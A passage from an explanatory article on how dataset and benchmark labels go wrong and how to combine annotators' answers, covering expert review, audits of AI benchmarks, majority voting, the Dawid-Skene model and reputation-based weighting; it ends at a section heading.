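When Stoica and colleagues trained and tested three AI models on the new labels instead of the old ones, the models' scores rose by an average of 14.3 points out of 100. For relations whose definitions had stayed the same, the average gain was only 7.4 points. This comparison is rough, but it suggests that the old labels contained plenty of real mistakes and that changed definitions account for a good part of the 23.9%. Some of the differences must also be mistakes in the new labels, since the crowdworkers agreed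 with each other only 82.3% of the time.

### Errors among suspicious items

Alt, Gabryszak and Hennig (2020) had found an even higher figure in a sample of 5,000 sentences from TACRED, where more than half of the labels were wrong. They had chosen these sentences because 49 AI models got them wrong most often. A model often appears to get an item wrong because the label is wrong, so such items are a good place to look for errors but a poor basis for estimating the error rate of the whole dataset. Half of the 5,000 sentences is only 2.4% of TACRED.

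Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, applied the same idea to eight sets of cybersecurity questions for testing AI models. They flagged 1,140 questions on which most of the models disagreed with the answer key. An automated checker with web search examined 998 of these. It marked the key wrong for 238 questions and right for 653, which leaves 107 without a clear verdict.

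The 238 errors are 23.8% of the flagged questions that the checker examined. Berriche and colleagues stress that this figure measures how well the flagging works, not the error rate of the benchmarks. The eight benchmarks contain 48,662 questions, so 238 errors are 0.5% of the total. The true rate is probably higher, because the models may give the same wrong answer as the key, or too few of them may disagree with it to raise a flag. If 1% of the unflagged questions have wrong keys, the overall rate is about 1.5%, and if 5% do, it is about 5.4%.

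To find out, somebody would have to audit a random sample of the unflagged questions as well. The overall error rate is then

(share flagged × error rate among the flagged) + (share unflagged × error rate among the unflagged).

The second term usually matters more because most items are unflagged. A requester who has experts review only suspicious items will correct more errors per hour, but won't know how many are left.

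### When the experts disagree

Experts also make mistakes, so projects often ask several of them. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, compared two ways of combining experts' answers. Three retina specialists graded photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. They used a five-grade scale, from no disease to the most advanced form. The specialists first worked separately, then discussed every photograph they had disagreed on until all three accepted the same grade.

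According to this final consensus, 210 of the 1,813 photographs clear enough to grade showed moderate or worse disease. The individual specialists had found between 74% and 82% of these cases. A majority vote of their original grades found 185 (88.1%) and produced only 10 false alarms among the other 1,603 photographs.

The discussion changed the majority-vote grades of 113 photographs, and 97 of these received a more severe grade. The majority had seen no disease in 58 of the 125 photographs that the specialists finally graded as mild. This makes sense if the usual mistake is to overlook a tiny lesion. Two specialists who miss the lesion outvote a third who notices it, but in a discussion the third can point it out.

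The discussions also showed that the specialists had started with different rules. When checking for a related condition, a swelling near the centre of the retina, some had counted warning signs within twice the distance that the study's protocol allowed. The standard definitions for retinopathy were ambiguous in places, and many disagreements disappeared once the specialists agreed on more precise ones. They said afterwards that these definitions were more precise than those they would normally use with patients.

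Krause and colleagues treated the consensus as the truth, so their figures can't measure how often discussion led someone to abandon a correct answer. The specialists also helped to create the reference used to score them, which probably inflated their scores. The choice of reference affected how much an algorithm for detecting moderate or worse disease appeared to improve. On a scale where 1 is perfect, its score rose from 0.952 to 0.986 against the majority vote and from 0.942 to 0.986 against the consensus, so the same improvement looked almost a third larger against the consensus.

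Discussion settled far fewer disputes in *GitReq* (Kamal, Kabir and Islam, 2026). The study sorted requests that software developers had posted on GitHub, a code-sharing website, into eight categories, such as security and performance. Seven software engineering experts labelled the requests after a three-hour training session and several hundred practice items. Three or four of them labelled each text separately, and the majority decided its category.

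Of the 8,554 texts, 2,437 had no majority. The experts discussed these and agreed on a label for 285, or 12%. They dropped the rest, for the following reasons:

| Reason for dropping the text | Number |
|---|---|
| Too unclear to classify reliably | 803 |
| More than one quality concern, but only one label allowed | 706 |
| Mostly program code | 421 |
| The experts still disagreed | 222 |

Most of these disputes had little to do with expertise. A request that concerns both security and performance has two correct labels, and discussion can't reduce them to one. The retina specialists could settle their disagreements by looking at the photograph again or tightening a definition, but neither would help the GitHub experts with a text that is too short or vague to classify.

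Kamal and colleagues discarded a quarter of the texts they had collected, including many of the hardest cases. The remaining 6,302 texts probably make a cleaner dataset, but a program that scores well on them will probably do worse on real requests, because nobody removes the unclear ones in advance.

### Two benchmarks that passed expert review

Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of 2,500 very difficult academic questions for testing AI models. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data, offered $500,000 in prizes to attract questions from specialists. They and their contributors describe the procedure in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026).

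Contributors supplied an answer and a detailed explanation with every question. Several leading AI models then tried to answer the question, which could go forward only if they failed. About 13,000 questions passed this test, from more than 70,000 attempts. Reviewers with graduate degrees gave each question one to three reviews and helped the contributors improve it. Organisers and expert reviewers then approved the final selection.

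The reviewers concentrated on whether each question followed the guidelines, for instance whether it was precise and had a single answer. They did not have to make sure that the answer was right. According to an earlier version of the same paper, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the instructions allowed three to five minutes for each question, and reviewers could skip checking the explanation if it would take longer than five minutes.

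Skipping this step was particularly risky because testing the questions on AI models first had concentrated the errors. If the contributor's answer is wrong, a model that gives the right answer appears to fail, and the question goes forward. If contributors' answers were wrong in only 3% of the 70,000 attempts and all of these questions got through, they would make up 2,100 of the 13,000 questions, or 16%. Berriche and colleagues used disagreement between models and the answer key to look for errors, whereas Humanity's Last Exam used it to choose questions.

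In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for scientific research, used human review and AI analysis to check the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It estimated that about 29% had answers that conflicted with published research, as reported in The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. Scientists have only ever made a few atoms of oganesson, and they expect it would be a solid.

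The organisers replied with their own audits. Before releasing the questions, they had asked students from leading American universities to solve a random sample of 200 in full. They then revised the collection and repeated the exercise with another 200. Whenever a student reported an error, the organisers, the student and the question's author discussed it until they agreed. This gave a final "expert disagreement rate" of 15.4%. A separate review of a set of questions in biology, chemistry and health found a rate of 18%, or 25% if a single dissenting expert was enough to count a question as disputed.

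The organisers argue that one reviewer is not enough, because in several cases only one reviewer knew of the decades-old paper or basic concept that confirmed the answer. This is a good reason not to trust a lone objector. They add that some questions draw on contributors' own experiments, which outsiders can't look up. This argument is weaker, because an answer that nobody else can check is a poor basis for marking a model wrong. Question writers also took part in deciding whether their own questions were faulty, and they are likely to defend their answers.

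Much of the gap between 18% and 29% comes from the rules for settling disputes, since the organisers got 25% with a rule closer to FutureHouse's. Even the lowest estimate is high for an exam, because if 15.4% of the answers are wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 85%. *HLE-Verified* (2026) later checked and revised the questions systematically, but left some of them disputed.

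A more careful review would ask separately about each possible fault in a question. The reviewers in *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2026) had to decide whether each question could be answered as written, whether the official answer was right and, for multiple-choice questions, whether any other option was also right. But an AI model helped them, so anchoring could affect their verdicts too.

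SWE-bench Verified shows that expert review can fall short even when reviewers are asked the right question. The benchmark tests whether AI models can fix real problems in open-source software, using automatic tests that run the model's code and check that it behaves as expected. In 2024 OpenAI asked 93 software developers to screen 1,699 problems from an older collection. Three developers rated each problem on whether the description was clear and whether the tests might reject a valid solution. OpenAI discarded a problem if even one of the three saw a serious fault, and published 500 of those that remained.

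In February 2026 OpenAI announced that the benchmark had lost its value, according to *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. AI models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that models often failed, and found faulty tests in at least 59.4% of them, or 82 problems. The 59.4% is another rate among suspicious items, so it doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. Still, at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems had faulty tests.

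The developers had read the tests to judge whether they were too strict, but that is hard to notice without a correct solution that fails, and OpenAI didn't ask the developers to write alternative solutions. The screening also didn't cover whether models had already seen the problems, which nobody could have discovered by reading the problems.

### Who counts as an expert

Experts are usually chosen for their qualifications, but these guarantee less than one might expect. Krause and colleagues also asked three general eye doctors to grade the photographs. Working alone, these doctors found 75% to 76% of the cases of moderate or worse disease, while the retina specialists found 74% to 82%. Two of the three specialists did no better than the general eye doctors, even though the reference came from the specialists' own discussions.

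Experts can agree even less when what they are judging is harder to define. For *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), specialists in fields such as psychology and communication read simulated conversations with chatbots and judged whether the chatbot passed various tests of its effect on people. On the four tests where several specialists rated the same conversations, pairs of specialists gave the same verdict 44% to 73% of the time.

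Training on the project's guidelines helps to close such gaps. Klie and colleagues cite Bayerl and Paul (2011), who reviewed earlier studies and found that annotators agreed more after more intensive training. Klie and colleagues argue that experts need training too, because they may know the subject but not the project's definitions. Yet they found only one paper in their survey that mentioned training its experts.

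Knowing what the data is for can matter as much as knowing the subject. *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* (Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial in which crowdworkers wrote reading-comprehension questions meant to be answerable by people but hard for AI models. In one group, experts, mostly the researchers themselves, rated the questions after each round, sent feedback and decided who could continue. In another, the best crowdworkers took over this role after the first round, using the same rating form and averaging five ratings for each question.

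On questions that all the human annotators answered alike, people outscored one of the AI models by 13.9 points when experts gave the feedback, 9.7 when crowdworkers did, and 7.0 when there was no feedback. Nangia and colleagues concluded that the crowdworkers' ratings were not an effective substitute for the experts'. The experts spent about half an hour on each worker, but their method still cost less, at $4.23 per question including their time, than the crowdworker method, at $5.

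When a label records a group's opinion, the best judge is a member of that group. For example, an ordinary user is a better source than a professor of linguistics on which of two answers a chatbot's users prefer. The chart scores that Xie and colleagues collected include some labels of this kind and some that benefit from expertise. An expert in data visualisation is more likely than a crowdworker to notice that a chart's axis exaggerates a difference, so it makes sense to let the expert overrule the crowd on that. But whether the colours go well together is partly a matter of taste, and if the scores are supposed to predict what ordinary readers will like, an expert who changes the crowdworkers' answers may make them worse.

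## Consensus: inferring the right label from many annotators

Many projects have no expert to consult, or far more items than experts could read. They can ask several annotators to label each item and keep the most common answer. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed that if every voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and they make their mistakes independently, the majority is right more often than any one of them. Its accuracy approaches 100% as the number of voters grows.

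A majority vote gives the right label when more than half of the annotators are right. If three annotators each label a yes-or-no item correctly with probability p, independently of one another, all three are right with probability p³, and exactly two are right with probability 3p²(1 − p). For p = 0.7, the majority is therefore right with probability 0.343 + 0.441, or about 78%. With five such annotators this rises to 84%, and with eleven to 92%. Adding a fourth annotator to three doesn't improve accuracy, because the requester has to toss a coin whenever the vote is two against two.

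### When more votes don't help

Condorcet's conditions are easy to state and hard to meet. The table compares three groups of annotators, all of whom are right on 70% of items overall:

| Annotators per item | 70% accurate on every item, independent errors | Everyone misreads the same 20% of items | 90% accurate on easy items, 40% on hard ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 77% | 72% |
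| 5 | 84% | 79% | 72% |
| 11 | 92% | 80% | 70% |
| 101 | almost 100% | 80% | 61% |

In the last column, 60% of the items are easy and 40% are hard. Annotators who are right 40% of the time on a yes-or-no question are worse than a coin, and voting makes them worse still: three of them reach 35% and eleven reach 25%. So it isn't enough for annotators to be better than chance on average. They have to be better than chance on each item, or extra votes will turn doubtful wrong answers into confident ones. (With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes, as long as no single wrong answer is more popular.)

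The middle column shows what happens when annotators share a misreading. Suppose a fifth of chatbot replies open with a refusal but then explain the forbidden method, and every annotator stops reading at the refusal and marks the reply harmless. On the other replies, annotators are 87.5% accurate and err independently. Adding votes soon removes nearly all the mistakes on those replies, but total accuracy cannot rise above 80%.

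Shared errors like this do occur. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) describes crowdworkers who judged public statements that professional fact-checkers had already rated. The set was balanced between truer and falser statements, yet the workers' ratings leaned towards agreement, so they must have agreed with many of the false ones. The design of the rating scale may have encouraged this. Vague instructions are another common cause of shared errors. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) argues that they cause most violations of independence, because annotators without a clear rule fall back on the content of the text, which influences them in the same direction. If so, rewriting the instructions will often help more than hiring more annotators.

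Condorcet also assumed that there is one right answer. If a GitHub request concerns both security and performance, a vote only shows which one came to mind first for more annotators. Whoever commissions the labels can keep the full distribution of answers instead of choosing one.

### How many crowdworkers match an expert

In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) tested whether crowdworkers could replace experts on five language tasks. They took items that experts had already labelled and collected ten answers to each on Amazon Mechanical Turk. All 21,690 labels cost less than $26.

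| Task | Items | Ten crowdworkers combined | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate a headline for six emotions and for how positive it is | 100 | correlation of 0.69 with experts | 0.60 for one expert |
| Rate how similar two words are | 30 | correlation of 0.952 with earlier ratings | 0.958 in an earlier study |
| Decide whether one sentence follows from another | 800 | 89.7% correct | experts agree on 91% to 96% |
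| Decide which of two events came first | 462 | 94% correct | none available |
| Choose the meaning of "president" in a sentence | 177 | 99.4% correct | 98% for the best software |

On the last task, the crowd disagreed with the experts once, over a sentence about "the Egyptian president". The expert label meant the head of a company, and nine of the ten workers correctly rejected it.

The number of crowdworkers needed to match one expert can be worked out only for the headlines, because six experts had rated each of them. Snow and colleagues measured how closely one expert's ratings followed those of the other experts, then averaged the ratings of more and more crowdworkers until the average matched the experts' ratings just as closely. On average, this took four crowdworkers. Two were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, while joy took seven and surprise nine. For fear, even ten crowdworkers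 fell slightly short of one expert.

The often-quoted figure of four is therefore an average over one task, and it depends on comparing a group with an individual. Averaging cancels out experts' personal quirks too, so the average of several experts would have been much harder to match.

The same effect helped when Snow and colleagues trained a simple program to recognise emotions in headlines. For five of the seven ratings, a program trained on one crowdworker's answer per headline did better than one trained on a single expert's answers. They suggest that every labeller has a strong bias, and that drawing labels from many workers dilutes it.

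They also tried weighting each worker's answers instead of counting all votes equally. They set the weights by using the expert labels as gold to estimate how often each worker answered "yes" when the truth was yes and when it was no. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.0 percentage points on the sentence task and 3.4 on the event-ordering task. A project with a small gold set should expect a smaller gain, because the test split the items into 20 parts and used the known answers for 19 of them, or 95% of the items, to estimate the workers' accuracy.

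### The Dawid-Skene model

Without gold items, a requester who wants to weight annotators faces a circular problem, because identifying the best annotators and finding the right labels each depend on the other. Dawid and Skene (1979) worked out how to estimate the labels and the annotators' error rates together in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They were concerned with patient records, in which many entries are subject to error and nobody has the true answers.

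Their model has a base rate for each class and a confusion matrix for each annotator. Write π(c) for the base rate of class c, and θ_j(c, k) for the probability that annotator j answers k when the true class is c. The model assumes that, once the true class is fixed, the annotators' answers are independent. If annotator j gave the answer y_j, the probability that the item truly belongs to class c is

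P(c | answers) = π(c) × ∏_j θ_j(c, y_j) / Σ_d [π(d) × ∏_j θ_j(d, y_j)].

The numerator multiplies the base rate by the probability of each answer the annotators gave. The denominator adds up the same product for every possible class d, so that the probabilities sum to 1.

For example, suppose half of all items are truly "yes". Annotator X is 90% accurate and answers yes. Annotator Y is 70% accurate and answers no. Annotator Z answers no to everything, including this item. The majority vote is no. In the model, the two possibilities have these products:

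- yes: 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.135
- no: 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.035

The probability of yes is 0.135 / (0.135 + 0.035), or 0.79. Z's answer doesn't affect this result, because it has the same probability whatever the truth is. The result does depend on the base rate. If only 10% of items were truly "yes", the same three answers would give yes a probability of 0.30, and the model's label would match the majority's.

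In practice the base rates and confusion matrices are unknown, so the requester estimates them and the labels in turns:

1. Start from the votes, for instance by treating the share of annotators who chose a class as its probability.
2. Estimate each annotator's confusion matrix by comparing their answers with these probabilities. Estimate each base rate as the average probability of that class over all items.
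3. Use the formula above to calculate new probabilities for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

This is an example of the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which Dawid and Skene called "slow but sure". Each round improves the fit, but the algorithm may stop at a solution that is better than similar ones without being the best overall.

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing*, show the back-and-forth on a tiny example. Three annotators decide whether two product listings describe the same product:

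| Pair | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | different | (no answer) | same | same |
| 2 | same | different | different | different |
| 3 | same | different | different | different |
| 4 | different | same | different | different |
| 5 | different | same | different | different |
| 6 | different | different | same | same |

A majority vote is wrong on pair 6 and tied on pair 1. Zheng and colleagues apply a simpler method than Dawid and Skene's, with one weight per annotator instead of a confusion matrix. The method first settles the tie as "same". Annotators 1, 2 and 3 then disagree with the current labels three times, twice and once, so their weights become 0, 0.41 and 1.10. Annotator 3 now outweighs the other two on pair 6, so its label changes to "same" and all six labels are correct.

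But if the tie had gone the other way, each annotator would have disagreed with the labels twice, and all three would have had equal weight. Six items are too few for a method like this, because one coin toss can decide who gets more weight.

### How agreement can reveal accuracy

It may seem odd that answers alone can show how accurate people are. A simple case explains it. Suppose annotators P and Q are equally accurate on both classes, with accuracies p and q. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Now measure each person's skill as u = 2 × accuracy − 1, which is 0 for someone tossing a coin and 1 for someone who is always right. The rate of agreement is then (1 + u_P × u_Q) / 2, so the requester can work out the product of their skills from how often they agree. Call this product m_PQ. With a third annotator, R, there are three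 products and three unknown skills, and

u_P² = m_PQ × m_PR / m_QR.

Suppose P and Q agree on 74% of items, P and R on 66%, and Q and R on 62%. Then u_P u_Q is 0.48, u_P u_R is 0.32 and u_Q u_R is 0.24, so u_P² is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. That makes u_P 0.8 and P 90% accurate. The same calculation, which uses no known answers, gives 80% for Q and 70% for R.

The method needs at least three annotators, since one rate of agreement can't determine two skills. Each pair has to share many items, or the rates will be too noisy to use. And because u_P is a square root, it could also be −0.8. The three annotators would agree exactly as often if their accuracies were 10%, 20% and 30% instead of 90%, 80% and 70%. The requester can't rule this out from the answers alone, so they have to assume that most annotators are better than chance, or supply a few known answers. *Comparing Bayesian Models of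 Annotation* (Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, 2018) used about five gold items per class for this purpose.

The most important assumption is that annotators' errors are independent. Suppose that P is 90% accurate and works alone, while Q and R paste every item into the same language model, which is 70% accurate. Q and R agree every time, and P agrees with each of them 66% of the time. The equation gives an estimated accuracy of 100% for Q and R and 66% for P. Every consensus label is then the language model's answer, which is right 70% of the time, but the estimated probability that it is right is close to 1.

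A majority vote would produce the same labels. The statistical model does harm afterwards, if the requester trusts its probabilities or removes P for poor work. More items won't help, because they only make the wrong estimates more precise. Gold items would help, because P would score 90% on them and the other two 70%.

With more annotators, one can sometimes notice that two of them agree more than their accuracies can explain. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) applies this idea to groups of AI agents that label items, many of them built on the same underlying model. Its method finds agents that have the same origin, or whose raw answers often coincide, and reduces the weight of the whole group. Looking for agents that make the same mistakes, as judged by the current consensus, would be circular if those agents were the majority, because their mistakes would define the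 consensus. Information about origin is safer to use than matching answers, because two excellent annotators who never copied anything will also give the same answers.

When people and AI models label items together, they may agree because the label is correct or because they share a bias. *JABER* (2026) estimates the probability of each explanation and updates it as new judgements come in.

Annotators can make the same errors without copying anyone, and then even knowing exactly how accurate each one is may not help much. In *Empirical Analysis of Aggregation Methods for Collective Annotation*, Qing, Endriss and colleagues had crowdworkers sort 300 questions from recorded conversations into four kinds. Rhetorical questions made up 15% of the set, but the most popular answer was correct for only 42% of them. Weighting each worker's answers by that worker's true accuracy, measured against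 expert labels, raised this to only 47%.

A different rule, which gave an answer more weight if the worker seldom used it, did much better and found 73% of the rhetorical questions. However, only 72% of the questions it marked rhetorical really were, compared with 90% for the simple vote. The accuracy weights used only one number per worker. A full confusion matrix for each worker might have recovered some of the rhetorical questions that those weights missed, because "rhetorical" is strong evidence when it comes from someone who rarely gives that answer, but it could not have recovered those that nearly everyone took for ordinary questions.

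### Extensions for hard items and careless annotators

Later models add other causes of error. GLAD, for example, includes the difficulty of each item. If q is an annotator's skill and d is how easy the item is, the chance of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + e^(−dq)), so a mistake on a hard item counts less against the annotator.

MACE assumes that, on each item, an annotator either gives the true answer or ignores the item and answers from habit. It needs fewer parameters per annotator than a confusion matrix, and it directly estimates who isn't trying. But the original model can already infer consensus labels despite the simplest kinds of cheating. Paun and colleagues examined a player of an online language game who had confessed to cheating and had given nearly every item the same label. The player's confusion matrix had almost the same row for every true class, so the answers cancelled out,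 as Z's did.

Paun and colleagues also tested a version of the Dawid-Skene model that pulls the estimates for each annotator towards the crowd average. This helps with annotators who have labelled only a few items, too few to estimate a full confusion matrix reliably.

### How much the models gain over a vote

Paun and colleagues compared six models with majority voting on three of the datasets from Snow and colleagues, and on answers from the language game, in which players marked what phrases in a text refer to. Zheng and colleagues compared 17 methods on five datasets, four of which involve choosing between classes. The table gives the accuracy of a majority vote and of the Dawid-Skene model:

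| Task | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | Compared by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 90% | 92% | Paun and colleagues |
| Which event came first? | 94% | 94% | Paun and colleagues |
| Which meaning of "president"? | 99% | 99% | Paun and colleagues |
| What does this phrase refer to? | 88% | 94% | Paun and colleagues |
| Are these products the same? | 90% | 94% | Zheng and colleagues |
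| Is this tweet positive about the company? | 93% | 96% | Zheng and colleagues |
| How relevant is this document? | 54% | 61% | Zheng and colleagues |
| How adult is this website? | 36% | 36% | Zheng and colleagues |

The gains range from zero to seven points. The model had little to correct in the sentences about presidents, since all the workers were at least 95% accurate. In the language game, a handful of good players gave most of the answers and many weak players gave the rest, so identifying the reliable players added six points.

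Only 12% of the pairs in the product task were truly the same product, so accuracy does not show how large the improvement was. Zheng and colleagues therefore also calculated an F1 score, which combines the share of true matches found with the share of claimed matches that are real. It rose from 59 to 72 out of 100. Annotators could easily tell that two products were different once they had spotted one difference, but they often failed to recognise a match. A confusion matrix measures these two abilities separately. No method that gave each annotator a single accuracy figure scored above 66.

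On the website ratings, all ten methods that Zheng and colleagues tried were right about 36% of the time, and extra answers stopped helping after the first five. If the workers had erred independently, more votes should have kept raising the accuracy. More likely, they shared their mistakes or had a different idea of "adult" from whoever wrote the answer key.

Some models did worse than a majority vote. On the product task, one method that also used confusion matrices but estimated them differently got only 65% right, 25 points below the vote. On the relevance task, two methods with a single accuracy figure per worker got 45% and 48% right, against 54% for the vote. For numerical ratings of emotion, the plain average beat every model. Modelling difficulty brought no clear benefit. GLAD also took more than an hour and a half on the relevance task, compared with 11 seconds for the Dawid-Skene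 model.

Adding gold items to these models made little difference. The workers who judged tweets had first answered 20 questions with known answers. When Zheng and colleagues used those scores as the starting point for the Dawid-Skene model, its accuracy fell from 96.0% to 95.9%. Each tweet had 20 answers, which were enough to show which workers were reliable. On the product task, with three answers per pair, simulated gold scores added 0.3 points.

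A small calculation helps explain why the gains are often modest. If three annotators are 80%, 70% and 70% accurate on yes-or-no items with a 50% base rate, the best possible rule is to follow the majority, because two 70% annotators who agree outweigh one 80% annotator. If the best annotator is instead 90% accurate, the best rule is to follow that person alone, but this raises accuracy only from the majority vote's 87% to 90%. *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (2025) derives general conditions of this kind and finds a range of crowds for which no more complicated method can improve on a majority vote.

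The Dawid-Skene model can also be a worse choice than majority voting for some crowds. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) compares two cases. When most annotators answer at random, their answers outweigh the experts' in a vote, but the model can identify the experts. When there are two types of item and some annotators are good at only one, the vote is more robust, because the model may give those annotators most of the weight on every item and get the other type wrong.

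Training an AI model on the labels can shrink the difference further. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) trained two simple text classifiers on labels derived from simulated votes. For one classifier, Dawid-Skene labels gave F1 scores 1.2 to 1.8 points higher than majority labels, with three, five or seven votes per item. For the other, the difference was always below one point, because the classifier was too weak for label quality to matter much. Real projects can't count on even these gains, because real annotators may misread an item in the same way, while simulated annotators do so only if the researchers program them to.

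Zheng and colleagues recommend the Dawid-Skene model as a good default, and a simple vote for projects with about 20 or more answers per item. The evidence supports this advice, as long as the requester also checks some labels against an outside reference.

### Letting a correct minority win

Sometimes the people who are right know that most others will be wrong. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) use this knowledge in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*. They ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how many others will give it, then select the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people chose than the group predicted.

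The main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but many people know only that Philadelphia is a large and historic city, so they say yes. Suppose that 60% of people say yes when Philadelphia is not the capital, and that 90% would if it were. Suppose also that people know both percentages and, before consulting their own memory, think the two situations equally likely.

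Someone inclined to answer yes treats that inclination as evidence. The probability that Philadelphia is the capital becomes 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%, so this person expects 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78% of people to say yes. For someone inclined to answer no, the probability is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4), or 20%, and the expected share of yes answers is 66%. Since 60% of the group say yes and 40% say no, the average prediction is 73%. "Yes" is therefore less popular than predicted, and "no" wins with 40% of the vote.

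Real people don't do this arithmetic, but their predictions followed the same pattern. Those who said yes thought nearly everybody would agree, while those who said no expected to be in the minority.

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. The rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 questions for which people had said how confident they were, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence.

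Voting fails most badly in cases like the artworks. For a work worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of recognising that it was worth more than $30,000, but the majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. Each professional leaned towards a low price because they knew that expensive works are rare, and the vote counted this shared knowledge once per person. The retina specialists who outvoted a colleague who had correctly spotted a tiny lesion may have had a similar problem.

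The improvement depended heavily on the subject. Errors fell by 48% on state capitals but by only 14% on general knowledge, in the only study that used workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Those workers predicted a split between 40% and 60% on 81% of the questions, and predictions that close to even rarely overturn a majority. Crowdworkers labelling thousands of items may well predict in the same lazy way. They would also have to answer two questions about every item instead of one.

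Peer prediction bases an annotator's pay on other people's answers, to reward honest work when nobody knows the right labels. Paying for simple agreement would encourage people to guess what the majority will say. The Bayesian truth serum instead pays more for answers that turn out more common than the group predicted, using the logarithm of the ratio of actual to predicted share. It also pays for accurate predictions. In the Philadelphia example, "no" earns about +0.4 and "yes" about −0.2, so people who know about Harrisburg have no reason to hide it. Prelec and colleagues suggest the scheme for controversial questions, where someone might enter a false prediction to help their preferred answer win.

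Zhang and colleagues' check for copied language-model answers is a scheme of the same kind. These schemes reward any information that annotators share, even if the requester did not ask for it. If annotators judge chatbot replies by the opening sentence, their labels will agree closely and earn good scores.

The surprisingly popular method has a similar limit, because it needs at least some annotators to know the right answer. If they all stop reading at the refusal, they will all answer "harmless" and expect the others to do the same, so there will be no correct minority for the method to identify.

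## Weighting annotators by reputation or trust tier

Requesters often know something about their annotators before the work starts, such as their gold scores from earlier jobs, their approval rating on a crowdsourcing platform, or whether they have a degree in the subject. This record is the annotator's reputation. Some requesters convert it into an annotator weight, a number that sets how much one person's answer counts in the consensus label. Others sort annotators into a few grades, called trust tiers.

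A requester can use reputation in three ways. Admission means giving work only to people with a good record, so everyone else has a weight of zero. Routing means sending the harder items to people in a higher tier. In weighted voting, everybody labels the same items, but answers from people with a better record count more. This can be expensive, because the requester pays in full for answers that may hardly count.

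### What goes into the record

| Record | How an annotator gets a good one | Whom it misjudges |
|---|---|---|
| Score on gold items | Matching the answer key | People who do well on clear items and badly on hard ones |
| Reviewers' verdicts | Giving answers the reviewer accepts | People who share the reviewer's mistakes |
| Agreement with the majority | Answering as most others do | People who are right when most are wrong |
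| Approval rate | Giving requesters no reason to reject the work | Careless people whose requesters never checked |
| Credentials | Study or experience in the subject | Experts who don't know the project's definitions |

Reviewers' mistakes make good and bad annotators look more alike, just as mistakes in an answer key do. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) models judges who estimate experts' accuracy, and its formula for their estimates has the same form as the formula for a faulty answer key. A reviewer who is right 90% of the time would rate a 90% accurate annotator at 82% and a 65% accurate one at 62%.

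Agreement with the majority can be measured without extra labels, but it overstates the accuracy of people who guess. Suppose three people label each yes-or-no item, and two of them are 80% accurate. If the third guesses by tossing a coin, they still agree with the majority on 66% of items, because their guess decides the vote whenever the other two disagree. The requester can correct for this by comparing each annotator only with the others. On items where the other two agree, the guesser matches them half the time.

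On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a worker's approval rate is the share of their submitted tasks that requesters accepted. Peer, Vosgerau and Acquisti (2014) found that workers with rates above 95% rarely failed questions that test attention, and gave better survey data than workers with lower rates. The filter seems to have become less useful since. Peer, Rothschild and colleagues (2022) compared several platforms and got poor data from Mechanical Turk even with filters of this kind. One possible reason is that some requesters accept all work without checking it, which raises workers' rates regardless of quality. Both studies were about survey answers, so they are only indirect evidence about labelling.

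Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, reviewed 135 hate speech datasets and found only 10 whose creators had chosen annotators by approval rate or similar data. Another 12 used tests, and the creators of 69 gave no clear account of any quality checks.

### A pass mark that left seven people

*RiskCueBench* (Luo, Prabhu and colleagues, 2026) set one of the strictest conditions for admitting annotators. It tests whether AI models can tell from the early part of a video that something bad is about to happen, such as a car crash or an arson attack. Mechanical Turk workers first had to label 50 videos that researchers had already labelled. To qualify, they had to match the researchers on more than 98% of the labels for whether a video showed a risk, and on more than 90% of the times and descriptions. The first condition required a perfect score, since 49 out of 50 is exactly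 98%, and seven workers met both.

An annotator who is 98% accurate would get all 50 right only 36% of the time, and one who is 95% accurate would do so 8% of the time. So this pass mark would exclude most very good annotators along with the bad ones. It was also higher than the 96% consensus that the three researchers who wrote the guidelines reached on their first 60 videos, after discussing their disagreements.

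The strictness may have done little harm, because the yes-or-no question was apparently easy. Two students with three hours of training matched the researchers on all 20 videos they labelled. Judging where the first sign of danger appears is harder, and a small group is a drawback for that task. If seven people share 1,648 videos equally and each video gets one label, about 235 labels depend on each person's idea of a warning sign.

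### The best weights for independent votes

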